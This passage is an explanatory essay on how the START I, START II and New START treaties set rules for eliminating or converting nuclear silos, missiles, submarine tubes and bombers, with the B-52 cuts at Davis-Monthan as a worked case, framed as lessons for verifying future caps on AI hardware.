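# How Arms Treaties Decided That a Strategic Weapon No Longer Counted, and What This Means for Capped AI Hardware

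## What the treaties counted and why leaving the count needed a rule

Strategic arms treaties limited the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia (until 1991, the Soviet Union) hold against each other. Two of them, START I and New START, set numerical ceilings on missiles, launchers and bombers, so both needed a rule for when one of these stops counting. A government over its ceiling has to get rid of the excess, and the other government needs grounds to believe that it did. The two sides settled on two methods, elimination and conversion. Elimination means destroying or disabling a weapon by an agreed procedure so that it can no longer serve its original purpose. Conversion means changing a launcher or bomber so that it cannot use the limited weapon but stays in service for something else.

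A compute cap, meaning a limit on the AI chips that a state or company may hold or on the computation it may use to train AI, would also need a rule for leaving the count, since owners scrap chips or move them to other work. States have applied such rules to nuclear weapons for decades and have long argued over whether conversions could be undone. The expiry of New START in February 2026 also provides a chance to see what happens to converted weapons once the limit is gone.

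### The weapons and the ceilings

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launches from an underground silo or a large vehicle on land. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) launches from a tube in a submarine's hull. A heavy bomber is a long-range aircraft of a type the treaty lists as able to carry nuclear weapons, such as the American B-52H or the Russian Tu-160. A missile's silo, vehicle or tube is its launcher. Both treaties count launchers as well as missiles, and most of the difficulties involve launchers.

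The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in July 1991. The Soviet collapse delayed its entry into force until 1994, and it expired in 2009, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022). The *START I Treaty* gave each side seven years, in three phases, to come down to 1,600 delivery vehicles (missiles with their launchers, and bombers) and 6,000 warheads. It also set sub-limits, including 1,540 warheads on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ICBMs.

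New START is the common name for the 2010 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Its negotiators dropped the sub-limits and kept three ceilings. Both sides met the ceilings by the deadline of 5 February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). In 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed, and it ended on 5 February 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia, 2026).

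| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 31 July 1991 | 8 April 2010 |
| In force | 1994 to 5 December 2009 | 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026 |
| Missiles, launchers and bombers | 1,600 deployed | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not |
| Warheads | 6,000 | 1,550 |

No treaty has replaced it. President Trump wants one that includes China, but China is resisting, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

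### Why negotiators counted launchers and not only warheads

Warheads do the damage, but a treaty that limited only warheads would be hard to verify. A warhead can be hidden in a bunker, and a missile's nose conceals how many warheads it carries. Silos, submarines and bombers are easier to see, because silos are fixed in the ground, submarines must eventually come into port, and bombers stand on airfields.

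Each side could watch all of these with "national technical means", the treaties' term for a state's own remote monitoring, chiefly by satellite, which the other side has agreed not to obstruct. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an analysis of New START's expiry, raises the possibility that states could verify launcher numbers and track bombers by remote sensing, even without inspectors on the ground. Launchers also matter because a stored warhead cannot threaten another continent until someone loads it on a missile or a bomber.

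Under START I, the parties calculated the number of deployed warheads instead of counting them. The Congressional Research Service explains that they counted silos, tubes and bombers, assumed that every working launcher held a working missile, and multiplied by a number of warheads fixed in advance for each type of missile. That number was usually the most warheads the missile had carried in tests. For bombers, the number was well below what the aircraft could hold. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry up to twenty.

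New START came closer to counting actual warheads. For missiles, it counted the reentry vehicles actually on board (a reentry vehicle is the cone-shaped shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere). Each side declared its own total. Up to ten times a year, inspectors from the other side could visit a base and check a missile, or three bombers, picked at random.

The treaty still counted each bomber by convention, as one warhead. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so an exact count would have come to zero. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the official US commentary, acknowledges the convention and defines a warhead as "a unit of account, not a physical item".

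The 2002 Moscow Treaty, which came between the two, capped deployed strategic warheads but had no counting rules, and each party could choose its own definition. The United States included bomber weapons stored near its deployed bombers. Russia counted no bomber weapons, reasoning that none were aboard a bomber.

Even with agreed rules, warheads were hard to track once cooperation ended. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped sending data. The State Department later reported that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit "by a small number" during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists cites this assessment, which relied on national technical means, as a sign of how capable remote monitoring can be. That seems fair, but the finding is heavily hedged, and it is hard to imagine a count of silos needing the same hedging.

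### How an item enters the count, and why it stays there

A treaty that limits objects has to specify when a new object comes under it. Article III of New START does this separately for each type. Missiles and mobile launchers came under the treaty when they first left the factory. A silo came under it when builders first installed and closed the door, a submarine's tubes when the submarine first entered the water, and a nuclear-equipped bomber when its airframe first left the assembly building.

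START I counted silos earlier, once workers had finished the excavation and poured the concrete, or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first. A satellite has some chance of detecting most of these events. To improve that chance, New START required 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory.

From then on the item stayed under the treaty, even if it was no longer in use, until its owner removed it from the count by an agreed procedure. Under START I, for example, an ICBM that a crew had lifted out of its silo still counted as though it were in the silo if it stayed at the base and no other missile replaced it.

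For years, the United States had to count silos and bombers it no longer used for nuclear weapons. Fifty silos had held Peacekeeper missiles until 2005, and another 50 had held Minuteman III missiles until 2008. All of them then stood empty, but because nobody had destroyed them, each still counted as a deployed missile with its fixed number of warheads. The Air Force had also stopped using the B-1 bomber for nuclear weapons, but the B-1 still counted because the Air Force had never altered it so that it could not carry them.

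New START was more lenient about empty launchers, but only for some of its limits. It distinguishes deployed launchers, which hold a missile, from non-deployed ones, which are empty or used for tests or training. When a crew unloads a missile, both the missile and its launcher become non-deployed, and the owner has five days to notify the other side. A bomber becomes non-deployed when it goes to a repair facility. These changes lower the deployed total, and any warheads on the missile drop out of the warhead total. The ceiling of 800 covers both deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, so the total under that ceiling stays the same.

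Suppose a country sits exactly at its limits, with 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 100 empty launchers. If it takes the missiles out of 50 silos, it has 650 deployed and 150 non-deployed, and the total is still 800. To launch a new submarine with 16 missile tubes, it must first remove 16 older launchers or bombers from the count, and emptying them is not enough.

American and Russian negotiators at first planned only two ceilings, one for delivery vehicles and one for warheads, and added the third during the talks. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* says they added it to limit each side's ability to "break out" of the treaty by loading launchers kept in reserve and so exceeding the deployed limits.

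New START did not limit non-deployed missiles or stored warheads, though each side had to keep the missiles at declared sites and report their locations. The limit of 800 launchers and bombers was therefore the main constraint on turning a stockpile into a larger deployed force. Launchers that left the count but could take missiles again within weeks would have made that limit largely ineffective.

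### Elimination and conversion

The hundred empty American silos are a clear example of elimination. In March 2011, a month after New START entered into force, the US Air Force began preparing to fill them with gravel. A silo full of gravel cannot launch a missile, and once the work is complete the silo no longer counts toward the limit of 800.

The B-52 is a simple example of conversion. The United States could alter some of these bombers so that they no longer carried nuclear weapons, base them apart from those that still did, and keep flying them with conventional bombs. The altered aircraft had to differ from the nuclear ones in ways that satellites or inspectors could see. A whole type, such as the B-1, could leave the treaty once its owner had converted or eliminated the last nuclear-equipped aircraft of that type.

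(The treaties also use "conversion" for refitting a launcher to take a different type of missile. A launcher that goes through this stays in the count under its new type, so it does nothing to lower the total.)

Conversion brought less relief from limits under START I. According to the article-by-article legal analysis *START I*, an eliminated item was no longer subject to the treaty's constraints, whereas a converted item became subject to whatever limits applied to converted items. Each side could have no more than 75 non-nuclear, training and former heavy bombers combined, and the treaty barred both sides from turning a non-nuclear bomber back into a nuclear one.

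Under New START, a converted launcher or bomber no longer counted toward any of the three ceilings, and its owner could use it for any purpose not inconsistent with the treaty. It therefore mattered more whether the conversion was real.

Under New START, elimination must leave the weapon "inoperable", so that it can no longer serve as a strategic offensive arm. START I had already used that word for SLBMs and for ICBMs for silos, and had let the owner choose the method. Conversion under New START must leave a launcher "incapable of employing" ICBMs or SLBMs, or a bomber incapable of employing nuclear weapons, and the owner must carry it out in a way that lets the other side confirm the result.

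Neither phrase specifies a length of time or a sum of money. A bomber without its nuclear equipment can't drop a nuclear bomb right away, but the wording leaves open whether it still counts as incapable if three months in a hangar with the parts available would restore it. Russia later argued that the American conversions of submarine tubes and B-52Hs failed on this point.

The two phrases do not mention the reversal cost, which is the money, time and visible activity needed to return a converted or eliminated item to the use the treaty limits. The 800 ceiling could prevent a breakout only if the reversal cost was high. The negotiators also needed the other side to be able to see that the work was done. And the owner had to be willing to pay for it, which is why the preamble to New START calls for verification "adapted, simplified, and made less costly" than under START I.

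These demands conflict. Under START I, a silo counted as eliminated only after its owner had dug it out to a depth of at least eight meters or blown it up to a depth of at least six. Either method is easy to see from orbit and very hard to undo. It is also expensive, which is probably part of why the United States left a hundred empty silos in its count. The Congressional Research Service calls New START's procedures "far less demanding", and the gravel-filled silos suggest that the cheaper rules did get silos out of the count. But a procedure that is cheap to carry out may also be cheap to reverse, depending on the physical work involved.

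## Destroying a silo, missile, submarine tube or bomber

START I's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items*, which both presidents signed with the treaty in 1991, sets out the physical work in detail, including depths, lengths and deadlines. Part Three of New START's protocol covers the same subject, but for most items it keeps only one or two of START I's steps.

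| Item | Elimination under START I | Elimination under New START |
|---|---|---|
| Silo | Remove or destroy the door, then dig the silo out to at least 8 meters or blow it up to at least 6 | The same, or fill the silo completely with debris, earth or gravel, or use a procedure the owner devises |
| Mobile missile | Burn or blow up any fuelled stage; crush, flatten, cut or blow up the motor cases, nozzles and front section | Destroy the first-stage motor |
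| Mobile launcher | Cut off the launch mechanism and cut it in half; shorten the chassis by at least 0.78 meters | Cut off the launch mechanism |
| Submarine tube | Remove the submarine's whole missile section, or the tubes with the hull around them | Remove the hatches, the fairings over them and any gas generators |
| Bomber | Sever the tail and the wings, then cut the fuselage in two | Make one cut, through a wing, the tail or the fuselage |

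### Silos

Under START I, crews first moved all missiles, containers and support equipment at least 1,000 meters from the silo, so that nothing nearby would confuse the other side's satellite analysts. Once they opened or removed the silo door, they had 180 days to get rid of the door and destroy the silo and its headworks (the structure at the top of the shaft) by digging or with explosives.

Neither method destroyed the whole shaft. The protocol let crews fill the shaft below the hole, but the hole had to stay open for satellites to see. To use the silo again, the owner would have had to rebuild the top six or eight meters and fit a new door, at a site the other side already knew. The protocol set no minimum depth for the hole at silos used only for training. According to the official US commentary, *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis*, these silos usually stood close to other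 buildings, and the negotiators made the exception for safety.

Under START I, a country could destroy a silo and keep its missile, because the treaty did not limit the number of silo-based or submarine-launched missiles in storage.

New START kept digging and explosives as options and added two more, one of which was to fill the silo to the top with earth, gravel or rubble from demolished structures, as the US Air Force did with its hundred empty silos. Filling the silo leaves the shaft intact, so an owner could in principle clear it out again, but the work would be slow and satellites would have a good chance of seeing it.

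The other new option was for the owner to devise its own procedure. The owner had to describe the procedure to the other side and, if the other side had questions, demonstrate it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed treaty issues. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the owner could use the procedure in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service says that the other side could not dispute or deny the method.

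Owners could choose their own method for eliminating silos and liquid-fuelled missiles, but had to follow the agreed steps for solid-fuelled missiles, mobile launchers and submarine tubes. The commentary doesn't explain the difference. Negotiators may have worried less about silos, which stay in place, than about equipment that moves.

### Mobile missiles and their launchers

In the 1980s, American negotiators feared that the Soviet Union could hide spare missiles and use them to reload its road and rail launchers during a war. START I therefore limited each side to 250 stored mobile missiles. To eliminate one, a side had to destroy most of the missile's structure while inspectors watched.

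The owner first had to remove the missile's reentry vehicles. It could also remove the guidance electronics and fuel and separate the stages. Crews then burned or blew up any stage that still held solid fuel. They crushed, flattened, cut in half or blew up the motor cases, the nozzles, the skirts between the stages and the front section, including the platform that had carried the reentry vehicles.

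Nobody could reuse the fuel in another missile. Both sides stated that they bonded solid fuel to the motor case rather than loading it as a removable cartridge. According to the legal analysis, the treaty also prohibited removing the fuel without destroying it.

The treaty also required crews to destroy the missile's launch canister, the long tube that holds it. Soviet negotiators treated the canister as an inseparable part of the missile. They said that their solid fuel was unstable and could explode outside the canister's controlled climate, so the treaty did not require them to remove the missile for inspectors to identify. Crews could crush, flatten, blow up or cut the canister. If they cut one built from segments, they had to cut every segment in two "at a location that is not an assembly joint".

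A canister taken apart at its assembly joints, where the factory joined the parts, can be put back together. Cutting through the middle of a segment forces the owner to make a new one or weld the old one at a point that its designers never meant to be a seam. The negotiators used the same rule for launch mechanisms and bombers. For bombers the wording is "obviously not an assembly joint", presumably so that an inspector or a satellite analyst could judge the cut without the manufacturer's drawings.

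Many of the rules also require pieces "of approximately equal size". Without that phrase, an owner could have cut a few centimeters off the end of a motor case and kept the rest nearly intact. START I required a one-piece canister to be cut into either two equal halves or three pieces, with each end piece at least 1.5 meters long.

To eliminate a road-mobile launcher, crews mainly had to destroy the erector-launcher mechanism, the frame and machinery that raise the missile upright for firing. They removed this mechanism and the supports that level the vehicle, then cut the mechanism's frame in half. They cut the mountings for the mechanism and supports off the chassis and cut each mounting in two. Finally, they cut at least 0.78 meters off the chassis behind the rear axle and cut that piece in two. According to the Congressional Research Service, this left the chassis too short to support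 a mobile ICBM.

START I also barred the owner from attaching anything to the chassis that would lengthen it again. The negotiators had learned this from the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet shorter-range land-based missiles. Soviet crews had cut up the SS-23 missile's launch vehicles under that treaty, then welded sections back onto some of them, according to the legal analysis.

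The repairs were not necessarily an attempt to rebuild launchers, since the Soviet government wanted to use old military vehicles in the civilian economy and a full-length truck is probably more useful than a shortened one. But they showed that crews could undo a cut with ordinary welding equipment, so the negotiators banned the repair as well as requiring the cut. START I still let the owner use the shortened vehicle for other work. It made no such allowance for railcars, which crews had to cut in half.

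New START relaxed nearly all of this. To eliminate a solid-fuelled missile, the owner only had to destroy the first-stage motor, and it could choose among three methods:

- Blow up the motor, after which no further step was necessary.
- Burn out the fuel, then either cut the empty case into two roughly equal pieces or make a hole in it at least one meter across.
- Wash out the fuel, then crush, flatten or halve the case.

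The focus on the first stage matches the counting rules. When an owner keeps its missiles in separate stages, as the United States does, New START counts each first stage as a missile. Under both treaties, an owner could also remove a mobile missile from the count by launching it.

For a mobile launcher, crews still had to cut off the erector-launcher mechanism, the leveling supports and their mountings, and remove the launch equipment. They no longer had to halve the frame or shorten the chassis. If the vehicle stayed in use at a site declared under the treaty, the owner had to paint it in a color or pattern that satellites could distinguish from a deployed launcher's. Paint is easy to change, so it was the missing mechanism that kept the vehicle from launching missiles.

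### Submarine tubes

START I's rules for submarines required the most destruction. After emptying the tubes and bringing the submarine to a declared yard, the owner could remove the entire missile section, the slice of hull containing all the tubes, within 270 days. Alternatively, it could cut out the tubes within 180 days, along with their reinforcements and every part of the inner hull, outer hull and superstructure that they passed through. It then also had to cut each tube into two roughly equal pieces and leave the pieces in the open beside the submarine until the work was complete.

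The American negotiators worried about how much hull would remain, and they obtained an assurance that Soviet yards would cut well outside the outermost tubes. A submarine whose tubes had been cut out also had to stay visible for at least ten days after the owner reported the work complete. According to the legal analysis, this was partly to stop a yard from keeping the ribs of the missile compartment or starting to rebuild it out of sight.

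After that, the owner could close the gap with a new section and use the submarine for something else. The new section could not have tubes for ballistic missiles, and the submarine had to look different from the outside. The submarine could carry vertical tubes for other weapons, such as cruise missiles, but only if they were too narrow for the owner's smallest SLBM. A narrow tube is a strong safeguard because widening it would require rebuilding the hull around it.

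Few owners would go to this trouble for an old submarine. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States essentially had to destroy a whole submarine to remove its tubes from the count.

Under New START, crews eliminate a submarine's launch tubes by removing all their hatches, the fairings above them (parts of the outer superstructure) and any gas generators, which help push a missile out of its tube. The tubes and the hull around them stay in place. Under START I, the tubes stopped counting once the hatches and fairings were removed, but crews still had to do the heavy cutting afterward.

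New START also required the owner to notify the other side if it moved such a submarine elsewhere for scrapping, and again when the scrapping was complete. The negotiators seem to have expected that most of these submarines would be scrapped, so paying to cut out the tubes first would make little sense. But a submarine missing only its hatches is much closer to working order than one whose tubes have been cut out of the hull.

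### Bombers

Under START I, crews eliminating a bomber could first remove its engines and any equipment that was not part of the airframe, except what inspectors needed to identify the aircraft. They then cut off the tail at a point that was obviously not an assembly joint, separated the wings from the fuselage, and cut the remaining fuselage in two through the area where the wings had been attached. They had 60 days to finish after cutting off the tail.

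The protocol let crews take the wings off "at any location by any method", so they could simply unbolt them. Exempting the wings from the assembly-joint rule was safe because the last cut went through the part of the fuselage that holds them, which left even an undamaged wing with nothing to attach to.

These rules could not work for the B-2, an American bomber that has no tail section. The two sides agreed not to eliminate such an aircraft until their joint commission had settled on a procedure.

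New START made a single cut enough to eliminate a bomber. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that the owner must remove or destroy "one of the basic elements of flight". The owner can cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two, as long as the cut is obviously not at an assembly joint. These options also cover the B-2, which could have a wing cut off.

### What the owner could salvage

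Both treaties let the owner keep many parts of the weapon. Under START I, the owner of a mobile missile had to remove its reentry vehicles but could keep them and the nuclear weapons inside, and the treaty did not restrict what the owner did with them afterwards. The owner could also keep the guidance electronics. The owner of a launcher could keep the launch instruments, and the owner of a bomber could keep the engines.

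The owner mostly had to destroy large structures, such as motor cases, hull sections and airframes. These take a long time to build and are hard to hide, and inspectors and satellites can see when one has been cut in half. Destroying the electronics would have been less convincing, since an owner can store spares in any warehouse and the other side cannot know how many there are. A treaty that allows salvage therefore depends on the large parts being hard for the owner to replace. Cutting up an old airframe would delay an owner much less if it had a factory still building new ones.

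The treaties also allowed for museums, training and accidents. Under START I, an owner could turn a bomber into a ground trainer by removing at least a third of each wing or the whole vertical stabilizer. It could also put a weapon on display after making it "inoperable and unusable" by any method. An owner that later took the weapon off display had to eliminate it in the normal way.

New START treated a weapon damaged beyond repair as eliminated, without requiring further cutting. Under the American commentary, this covers damage so expensive to fix that repair is impractical. At least here, the official reading of the rules includes the cost of reversal, though it gives no figure.

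### Why New START loosened the rules

The United States asked for cheaper procedures before the negotiations had properly begun. In May 2009, the State Department sent its embassy in Moscow the *U.S. Non-Paper on Elements of a START Follow-on Treaty* (2009), an informal diplomatic document for American negotiators to give their Russian counterparts. The document, which later leaked, proposed exploring "simpler and less expensive elimination and monitoring procedures" and gave silos and heavy bombers as examples.

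It also contained the more radical idea that the new treaty would not cover bombers their owner could not return to service "without considerable time and expense." That would have made the difficulty of reversal itself the test. An old bomber stripped for parts in the desert might have passed without being cut up. New START instead made a bomber's elimination depend on a physical act that the other side could see.

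The Russian government seems to have shared the aim of making verification simpler and cheaper. New START's preamble states this aim, which goes back to a Joint Understanding that Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in July 2009. The Joint Understanding also covered eliminations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*, neither government had wanted to extend START I unchanged, because some of its provisions had begun to interfere with military programs on both sides. Russia also pressed for easier treatment of mobile ICBMs, since the old restrictions affected only Russia, the one side that had them.

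New START's rules appealed to the United States because they let it reach lower ceilings without giving up equipment it still wanted. Edward Warner, who represented the Secretary of Defense in the talks, told senators in *Testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee* (2010) that the Pentagon's leaders accepted the new limits on the condition that converted B-1B bombers, cruise-missile submarines and any future conventional-only B-52Hs would not count. Those exemptions concerned conversion, but the same interest lay behind the simpler elimination rules. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Flexibility, Thy Name is New START* (2010) had argued that simpler rules, together with the range of ceilings under discussion, would spare the United States any significant change to its nuclear forces.

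The two governments wanted looser rules to save money, but they also had to be willing to accept the risk. The Congressional Research Service attributes that willingness to greater trust and better knowledge. By 2010, the United States had fifteen years of START I data on Russia's mobile missiles, and had counted them as they entered and left the force. The Soviet Union had built dozens of new missiles a year in the 1980s, but Russia was adding fewer than ten. Because Russia was struggling to fill its quota, it had little reason to rebuild old launchers in secret.

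This was a reasonable judgment about Russia in 2010, but it depended on the circumstances at the time. Relations could worsen and production could speed up, and an item eliminated under the lenient rules would be no harder to restore than before.

The money saved by the changes is also hard to estimate. The non-paper gives no figure with its request, and the Congressional Research Service says only that disabling a silo by the owner's chosen method "could be far less costly". The difference in physical work is much easier to see, most clearly in the American B-52s.

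### Cutting up the B-52s at Davis-Monthan

The US military stores thousands of retired aircraft at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base, near Tucson, Arizona. On 24 June 1993, Air Force officials authorized the destruction of 365 B-52s there to comply with START I. The work began that August, more than a year before the treaty entered into force.

Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in nuclear history* describes how crews destroyed the bombers. They stripped each one of usable parts, then used a tall crane to drop a 13,000-pound steel blade on it four times. Two blows cut off the wings and two cut the fuselage into three, leaving five pieces. These cuts match the START I protocol, which calls for severing the tail, the wings, and the fuselage where the wings join it. The pieces lay in place for three months so that Russian satellites could see them, and then the Air Force sold them for scrap.

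The work under New START was smaller in scale and much neater. The bombers were B-52Gs, an older model than the B-52H that still flies. The 309th Aerospace Maintenance and Regeneration Group (AMARG), which runs the storage yard, described the first elimination in its October 2011 newsletter. Workers applied the assembly-joint rule by drawing a line around the rear fuselage between two production breaks, where the manufacturer had joined sections of the airframe. They then cut along the line with a K-12 saw, a power cutter much like those firefighters use in rescues (AMARG, 2011).

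Making a single saw cut took less work than cutting a bomber into five pieces, but the result was harder to see from space. With the tail left in place, the aircraft might have looked complete in a satellite image, so a crane lifted the tail onto a cradle that held it at about 30 degrees to the fuselage. The base's wood mill built the cradles, as Pittman reported in *Eliminating BUFF aircraft for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2011). A caption to the U.S. Air Force's *The final elimination of a B-52G* (2013) adds that the tail had to sit at least six feet from the fuselage.

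The group planned to cut up one bomber a month but went faster. It cut the 39th and last on 19 December 2013, a little over two years after the first, as Slavin reported in *AMARG cuts final B-52*. KPBS's *Once A Mighty Bomber, A B-52 Meets Its End In The Desert* (2013) describes a saw cutting through the aluminum skin of a B-52 until the tail came off.

That aircraft had not flown for more than twenty years. The Air Force had retired its B-52Gs from 1990 onward, but each one still counted until its tail was cut off. Cutting the tails off 39 of them therefore lowered the American total by 39 without taking any working bombers out of service. Together with the hundred silos that were already empty, the United States removed 139 launchers and bombers from the count without reducing its active force. The reduction did eliminate a reserve, though even before the cutting, it would have taken a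 great deal of work to get any of these bombers flying again.

Crews may have switched from blade to saw before New START. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Last B-52G Falls to New START* quotes a spokeswoman for the group as saying that 97 B-52Gs, "surgically cut" under START I and New START, remained in storage at the base. New START accounts for only 39 of them, so crews must have cut at least 58 under START I and kept the remains instead of selling them for scrap.

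## Converting a submarine tube or bomber that stays in service

The B-52Gs that crews cut up in the Arizona desert had stopped flying years earlier. A government that wants to lower its count but keep a bomber or submarine in service has to convert it instead. Between 1991 and 2010, negotiators changed their minds considerably about how much physical work a conversion should involve.

### Changing a bomber's category under START I

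START I sorted heavy bombers by what they could carry. It set the tightest limits on bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The next categories, in order, were bombers equipped for other nuclear weapons, bombers equipped only for non-nuclear weapons, and finally training bombers and "former heavy bombers", which could not carry weapons for striking ground targets.

Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination*, crews converted a bomber to a more limited role by altering every weapons bay. They also removed or altered every external joint where a weapon or a pylon (the strut that holds weapons under a wing) could attach. To end only the bomber's cruise-missile role, they had to make the bays and joints unable to carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles. For a non-nuclear bomber, the bays and joints had to be unable to carry any nuclear weapon,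 and for a trainer, any air-to-surface weapon.

The protocol gave no measurements for this work. Its negotiators let the owner decide how to alter a bomb bay, although they insisted on cutting 0.78 meters off a truck chassis.

They could probably accept this because a converted bomber stayed under the treaty. It went to a viewing site for up to 20 days so the other side could inspect it, and then began to count in its new category. An American bomber that no longer carried cruise missiles stopped counting as ten warheads, which was a real gain for its owner. But a non-nuclear bomber still took up one of the 75 permitted places and could not return to a nuclear role. Even if a conversion proved inadequate, the other side was still keeping track of the aircraft.

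START I had no equivalent for submarines. A missile tube counted as long as it stayed in the hull, so a navy that kept a submarine in service had to keep counting its tubes.

### Concrete, steel rings and a right of return in START II

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. Its conversion rules were far stricter for silos than for bombers, but the treaty never entered into force, so nobody carried out a conversion under them.

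START II would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, including heavy ICBMs, the largest of them. The owner of a heavy-missile silo could destroy it by START I's methods. It could also convert up to 90 such silos to hold a smaller missile with a single warhead, in three steps:

- Open the door and take out the missile and its canister.
- Pour concrete into the bottom of the silo to a height of five meters.
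- Fit a ring, no more than 2.9 meters across, into the upper part of the silo.

The concrete made the silo too shallow for the old missile, and the ring made it too narrow. The owner had to install the ring so that removing it would destroy both the ring and its attachment to the silo. This requirement resembles START I's rule against cutting at assembly joints, since in both cases the negotiators wanted to stop the owner from easily undoing the work.

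Inspectors could watch the whole pour or measure the silo's depth before and after it. They could also make four extra visits a year to converted silos to count the warheads on the new missiles, and could check then that the ring was still there. The treaty also required the owner to destroy every heavy missile or use it up in a space launch, so even if someone had chipped out the concrete, there should have been no heavy missile left to put in the silo. A converted silo still counted as the launcher of a missile with one warhead.

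START II required almost no physical work to convert a bomber. Each side could reassign up to 100 bombers to a conventional role if they had never been counted as carriers of long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The treaty stated that no conversion procedures were necessary. The owner gave 90 days' notice, and from then on the aircraft's weapons no longer counted toward the warhead total. START II's data listed the American B-1B as equipped for 16 nuclear weapons, so reassigning one would have lowered the total by 16 without any work on its bomb bays.

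Instead of requiring physical changes, the treaty restricted how the owner used and based the aircraft. The owner had to keep reassigned bombers at different bases from nuclear ones, at least 100 kilometers from any stored nuclear weapons for bombers. Their crews could not train for nuclear missions. The aircraft also had to differ from nuclear bombers of the same type in ways visible to both satellites and inspectors.

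The owner could also return a bomber to its nuclear role with another 90 days' notice, though it could never reassign that aircraft out of that role again. The negotiators accepted that a government could reverse the change and required it to warn the other side first. This is more candid than claiming that a bomber with intact bomb bays can no longer carry nuclear bombs. The approach depends on the treaty staying in force, because a government that has left the treaty has no duty to give notice.

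### New START's menus

Under New START, a converted launcher or bomber could stop counting toward any of the three limits, so conversion had to achieve more than it had under START I. Yet the negotiators required less physical work. They wrote a short list of conversion options for each kind of item.

| | Submarine tube | Heavy bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the structure | Reduce the tube's height or diameter until it cannot hold the owner's smallest deployed SLBM | Modify the weapons bays and the external attachments for weapons and pylons |
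| Alter the equipment | Remove critical components, such as the gas generator | Modify the launcher assemblies, which hold and release the weapons |
| Owner's own procedure | Any other method that leaves the tube incapable of launching an SLBM | Any other method that leaves the bomber incapable of employing nuclear weapons |

The owner could use any one of these procedures, though this is easy to miss. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *New START controversies* (2018), a post on arms-control analyst Pavel Podvig's website, at first suggested that the United States ought to pour concrete into its converted tubes or do something similar. Podvig added an update after a correspondent pointed to the treaty's protocol, where the words "carried out using any of the procedures" made concrete optional.

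Shrinking the tube is the sturdiest method for submarines, but it is awkward on a submarine that must still dive. The idea comes from START I's rule on tubes in rebuilt submarines. A reader commenting under Podvig's post objected that filling a tube with concrete would upset the submarine's buoyancy, and Podvig replied that a navy need not fill the whole tube.

The same reader raised a better objection to the option of removing components. The reader wrote that the treaty didn't make clear which components were critical, and that the tubes for Russia's RSM-54 missile have no gas generators. Podvig answered that Russia would have to remove something else or devise its own procedure. So Russian engineers would have had to work out how to apply an option that was fairly clear for the US Navy.

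The negotiators also loosened START I's wording for bombers. START I had required work on the "external attachment joints", whereas New START refers to "external attachments". According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the broader term allows the owner to modify other parts of the attachment instead of the joint where the pylon meets the aircraft.

Another change of wording may matter more. START I required bays and joints that were incapable of *carrying* nuclear weapons, whereas New START required a bomber incapable of *employing* them. A bay that cannot carry a weapon has to be the wrong shape or lack the right fittings, but a bomber that can carry a weapon might still be unable to employ it if the crew cannot arm it. The United States used this difference when it converted B-52Hs.

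New START also let an owner convert individual tubes. Under START I, an owner had to remove all of a submarine's tubes or none. Under New START, it could convert four and send the submarine to sea with the other twenty still in use.

### How an owner could devise its own procedure

The rule that let an owner invent its own way of eliminating a silo also covered conversions of silos, submarine tubes and bombers.

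The owner did not have to describe the procedure until it sent notice that it had begun the work. If the other side had a question, the owner could give its demonstration in the Bilateral Consultative Commission with descriptions, diagrams, drawings or photographs, or on site if both sides agreed. The commission then recorded the procedure, and the owner could use it for other items of the same type. Separately, the owner had to exhibit the first converted item of each type, even if it had picked a procedure from the menu.

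The other side did not vote on the procedure at any point in this sequence. According to Podvig on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, the treaty required the owner to give a demonstration if the procedure was ambiguous or failed to achieve the goals of conversion, but the owner met this obligation even if the demonstration did not convince the other side.

It is less clear whether the owner had to wait for the discussion. In the official American commentary, the commission records the procedure and the owner "may thereafter" use it, which suggests that recording had to come first. But the next sentence says the owner "would not be obligated to delay the use of the new procedures" during the talks. This is an American reading of the treaty, and the protocol itself does not say it.

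At least one senior American officer described the rule differently. Before the B-52H work began, Major General William Chambers, who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, told reporters that the conversion method "has to be approved by both parties to the treaty", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Chambers may have been speaking loosely, or the Air Force may have expected to need Russia's agreement in practice, whatever the legal position, because the treaty required a conversion that the other side could confirm. The two governments later fell out over the difference between a right to confirm a conversion and a right to approve it.

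### Four tubes on each submarine

The US Navy had 14 Ohio-class submarines that carried Trident II missiles, each with 24 tubes, or 336 in all. It disabled four tubes on every boat, which removed 56 from the count and left 280.

Kristensen (2018), in *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*, found in the treaty's published data that the Navy had converted no submarine tubes by September 2016, more than five years after the treaty took effect. It finished the work a year later. In the last six months it converted tubes on five submarines, two of which were in drydock for refueling anyway, so it must have converted those on the other nine over the previous winter.

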